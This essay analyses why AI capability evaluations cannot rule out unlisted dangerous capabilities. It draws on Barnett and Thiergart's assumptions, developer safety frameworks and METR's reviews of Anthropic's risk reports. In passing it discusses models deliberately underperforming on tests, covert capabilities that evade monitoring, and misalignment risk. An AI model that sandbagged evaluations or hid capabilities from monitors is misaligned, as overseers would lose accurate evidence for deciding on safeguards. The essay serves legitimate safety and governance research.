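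Anderljung and colleagues want regulation to cover highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone has found them. Developers would assess the risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, and repeat the assessment if someone later discovered something significant. They concede that their definition of these models is too imprecise for use in law, and that researchers dispute whether capabilities improve in sudden jumps. But their case doesn't depend much on that dispute, because a capability can improve smoothly without anyone having tested for it.

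### Three assumptions behind a reassuring test result

Evaluators usually avoid testing a truly dangerous task directly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe what they do instead. They list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, try to get the model to do the proxies, and call for precautions if it succeeds. If the model fails, they take it to be safe in that respect. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue that evaluators should have to state and defend the assumptions behind this inference. For an existing model there are three:

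1. The evaluators have listed every relevant threat.
2. Any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy.
3. If the model can do the proxy, the evaluators' prompts and tools will bring this out.

For a harmful task h with proxy p, the proxy and elicitation assumptions form a chain:

$$\text{Can}(m,h) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Can}(m,p) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{evaluators see } m \text{ do } p.$$

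Evaluators assume that a model able to do a harmful task h can also do a test task p. If they don't see the model do p, they conclude that it can't do p and therefore can't do h. The listing assumption is meant to ensure that this argument applies to every harmful task.

An unlisted capability can break this argument in more than one place. If the capability is harmful in itself, the list is incomplete. If it gives the model a new way to do a harmful thing that is on the list, the proxy assumption is false. Barnett and Thiergart call this new way an "unanticipated alternative path". When one exists, failing the proxy task no longer shows that the model can't do the dangerous task.

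The elicitation assumption can fail even when the list is complete. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type. Naptime researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, which is software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% of the flaws in one attempt and all of them when allowed several. Anyone who had based a bound claim on the 5% result would have badly underestimated a capability that was already on the list.

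In-context learning also makes it harder to show that a system will stay within limits. If a dangerous task needs five skills and the model has only three, a user may be able to teach it the other two in the prompt, and evaluators have no good way to tell in advance whether this will work. A model might also deliberately underperform during a test. Fine-tuning the model on worked solutions can help expose this, but only for tasks that people know how to solve.

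Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower limits on a model's capabilities but never upper ones. This is logically right, but a failed test can still be strong evidence about closely related tasks. If skilled testers spend weeks trying and a model still can't write a ten-line program, it very probably can't write an operating system. They accept something similar, that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Failed tests are much weaker evidence about tasks that depend on different skills, and an unlisted capability may well depend on such skills.

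How much evaluators need to find also depends on who might use the capability. They can rule out misuse by people without finding everything a model can do, as long as they are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators can have advantages, such as fine-tuning access and versions of the model without safety training, but they lose these if someone steals the weights. Outdoing human attackers is not enough if the model might act harmfully on its own initiative. Models learn from far more varied material than any person does, so one might find a route that no human would consider, which makes the listing assumption much harder to defend.

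Claims about models that don't exist yet need even more evidence. Developers usually look for precursors, milder capabilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop if they see them. This works only if the precursors come first, and far enough ahead for a scheduled test to catch them. Howe's early signal of induction came far enough ahead in tiny networks, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that for most dangerous capabilities, nobody can predict the size of the gap between precursor and capability, or show that there is one.

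They propose that regulators make developers publish and justify all these assumptions, and halt the development of high-risk systems when the justifications are inadequate. They also argue that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for autonomous systems, so if regulators agreed, the rule would stop the development of high-risk autonomous systems almost at once. Regulators could still require developers to publish their assumptions without adopting the halt, and that requirement seems sensible even to someone who thinks a halt would go too far.

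### Listing harms instead of capabilities

A developer might reply that nobody needs a complete list of capabilities. There may be endlessly many things a model can do, but there are relatively few kinds of catastrophe. An evaluator could list them, identify the steps that every route to each one must include, and test whether the model can do those steps. A model that can't do a necessary step can't cause that catastrophe, whatever else it has learned.

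This is a good reply, and it greatly shortens the list. Its weak point is the word "necessary", as a harmless example shows.

Suppose a museum runs a treasure hunt in which children open a chest with a four-digit code. The code is in a message written in an invented alphabet, and clues to the alphabet are scattered through ten rooms. The organiser wants to be sure that children can't skip the trail by asking an AI model on their phones. The only harm to list is getting the code without following the trail. The organiser reasons that the model would have to decipher the message to get the code, and so tests it on fifty messages in similar alphabets. It deciphers none, as a forecaster had correctly predicted a year earlier.

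On the day, a child tells the model which museum she is in and asks what the code might be. People often choose memorable dates for codes, so the model suggests 1887, the year the museum opened, and that code opens the chest.

The organiser correctly judged the model's ability to decipher messages and had listed the only harm that mattered, but wrongly assumed that the only way to get the code was from the message. A longer list of alphabets or a more precise estimate of how many messages the model could decipher would not have helped. The organiser can now choose a random number to prevent guessing, but next year a child might photograph the lock and ask the model which buttons look most worn.

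Every route in the museum ends with someone entering a code at the lock, so the museum can put a check at that step. An attendant who checks that children have completed their trail cards before letting them try the lock will stop both the guessers and the button-readers, without knowing how any of them got the code. Similarly, Anderljung and colleagues suggest that companies that make DNA to order should screen the orders for dangerous sequences. This check works however a customer obtained the design, provided that the customer can't get the material elsewhere.

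Listing harms works best when the necessary step takes place in the world, where people can watch it. When the step is a piece of reasoning inside the model, evaluators rely on their ability to imagine alternatives. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar difficulty with testing whether a model behaves as intended. Nobody can put a model into every possible situation, so the company relies on evaluations in more limited settings, and a central research question for it is how well the results carry over to unfamiliar ones.

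### Settling for a probability

Nobody requires certainty from bridges or medicines, so a developer may reasonably offer a probabilistic bound, for example that the chance of a model enabling a catastrophe within a year is below one in a thousand. That chance has two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P(\text{harm by a listed route}) + P(\text{harm by an unlisted route}).$$

Testing can reduce the first term, but the second needs separate evidence. A developer who leaves out the second term is in effect assuming it is zero.

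Insurers would look at the track record. Suppose that twenty earlier models passed similar tests and none later turned out to have a seriously harmful unlisted capability. If every model had the same independent chance of such a surprise, the developer could be 95% confident that the chance was below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 models without a surprise, and lowering it to 0.1% would take nearly 3,000. Barnett and Thiergart similarly complain that forecasts of future capabilities lack good track records, which may be hard to build before models become dangerous.

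The calculation also assumes that the next model is no more likely to cause trouble than earlier ones, which is hard to believe if it is much more capable. A low estimate is still reasonable for models much like past ones, because the unlisted capabilities in the best-documented cases, such as recommending films and solving mazes, did no serious harm, and most things a model could learn to do are probably just as harmless.

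Other evidence could reduce the uncertainty about threats that evaluators haven't tested. Predicting performance from task descriptions would let them screen far more possible threats than they could test, and automated search might find a few that nobody had imagined. Both methods would still miss any threat that neither people nor models had described. Restricting a system's access to the outside world may help more, because the restrictions would also apply to ways of causing harm that nobody has listed.

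An estimate of the risk that a system will exceed its limits still depends heavily on judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI "even over a horizon of months". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and good results on a company's alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. An expert's estimate can still be useful, but outsiders can't assess a figure like one in a thousand unless they can see what it is based on.

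### What rules and company policies require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Developers must also look for other risks. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing meant to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of the model's capabilities and emergent properties.

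The Code is therefore unusual in requiring developers to search for unlisted capabilities. But developers judge whether a model is acceptable by comparing it with measurable tiers for each risk they have identified. An unexpected ability found in open-ended testing will affect that judgement only once somebody has worked out which risk it bears on.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has moved from an explicit promise to look for unknown risks to a stricter test for known ones. The first version, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also committed the company to keep searching for catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified. The April 2025 revision tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria, one of which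 is that OpenAI can measure the relevant capability. Some areas that don't yet qualify, such as a model's ability to work alone for long periods or to underperform deliberately, are research categories.

The measurability criterion makes sense because a company can't enforce a threshold it can't test, but it may keep a danger off the main list because people don't yet understand it well enough. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI's framework combines automated scores with deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers, who have a better chance of noticing something unexpected.

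Other developers' policies mostly set thresholds in the same few areas, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Barnett and Thiergart note that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies explicitly relied on a safety buffer, a gap between the first warning signs and real danger. Anthropic has since moved towards a different approach, and thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the third version of its policy as built around flexibility and making a strong argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic publishes a report on its overall risks every three to six months.

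An argument can account for a capability that no threshold mentions, so in principle it handles unlisted capabilities better than a fixed list does. But nobody outside the company can know beforehand what would count as a failure. thezvi thinks that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, and that the arrangement therefore depends on trust.

Even a listed threshold may be hard to apply. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams used the model for research on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the decision but asked what number would have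 changed it. Without that number, the rule for judging whether a model has reached the threshold is incomplete.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means acting on aims the developer did not intend. Two of the supporting claims closely match the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want stated. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much without being noticed. The other is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which is another name for the listing assumption. Anthropic acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

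METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

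The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that there were no redactions and that no conclusions changed during the process.

An argument from limited capability is only as good as the developer's knowledge of what the model can do. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it must be able to, it must try, and nobody must stop it:

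$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries} \mid \text{able}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{able, tries}).$$

Suppose evaluators put the capability factor at 1% but have little evidence about alignment and safeguards, so they set each of those factors at 50%. The risk comes to 0.25%. If the model has an unlisted capability that makes the true capability factor 50%, the risk is really 12.5%. If the evaluators instead had strong evidence about alignment and safeguards and could set each of those factors at 1%, the same mistake would raise the risk from 0.0001% to only 0.005%. The figures are invented, but they show that a mistake about capability adds much less risk when the other factors are low. Jurkovic and colleagues were relying mostly on the capability factor, which unlisted capabilities affect most directly.

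METR's other reviews show that it can be hard to agree even about a closely watched capability. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its earlier argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on extensive access to unpublished data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Agreement was difficult even though the automation of research was a named risk with its own threshold and the two organisations shared much of the evidence.

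Limited capability is also only a temporary reason to expect a system to stay within limits. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of task that a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 in the three to six months between Anthropic's risk reports. Kinniment and colleagues also found that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR published its October review about three months after the date its judgement applied to, and by then the trend implied that the best models could handle tasks nearly twice as long as on that date.
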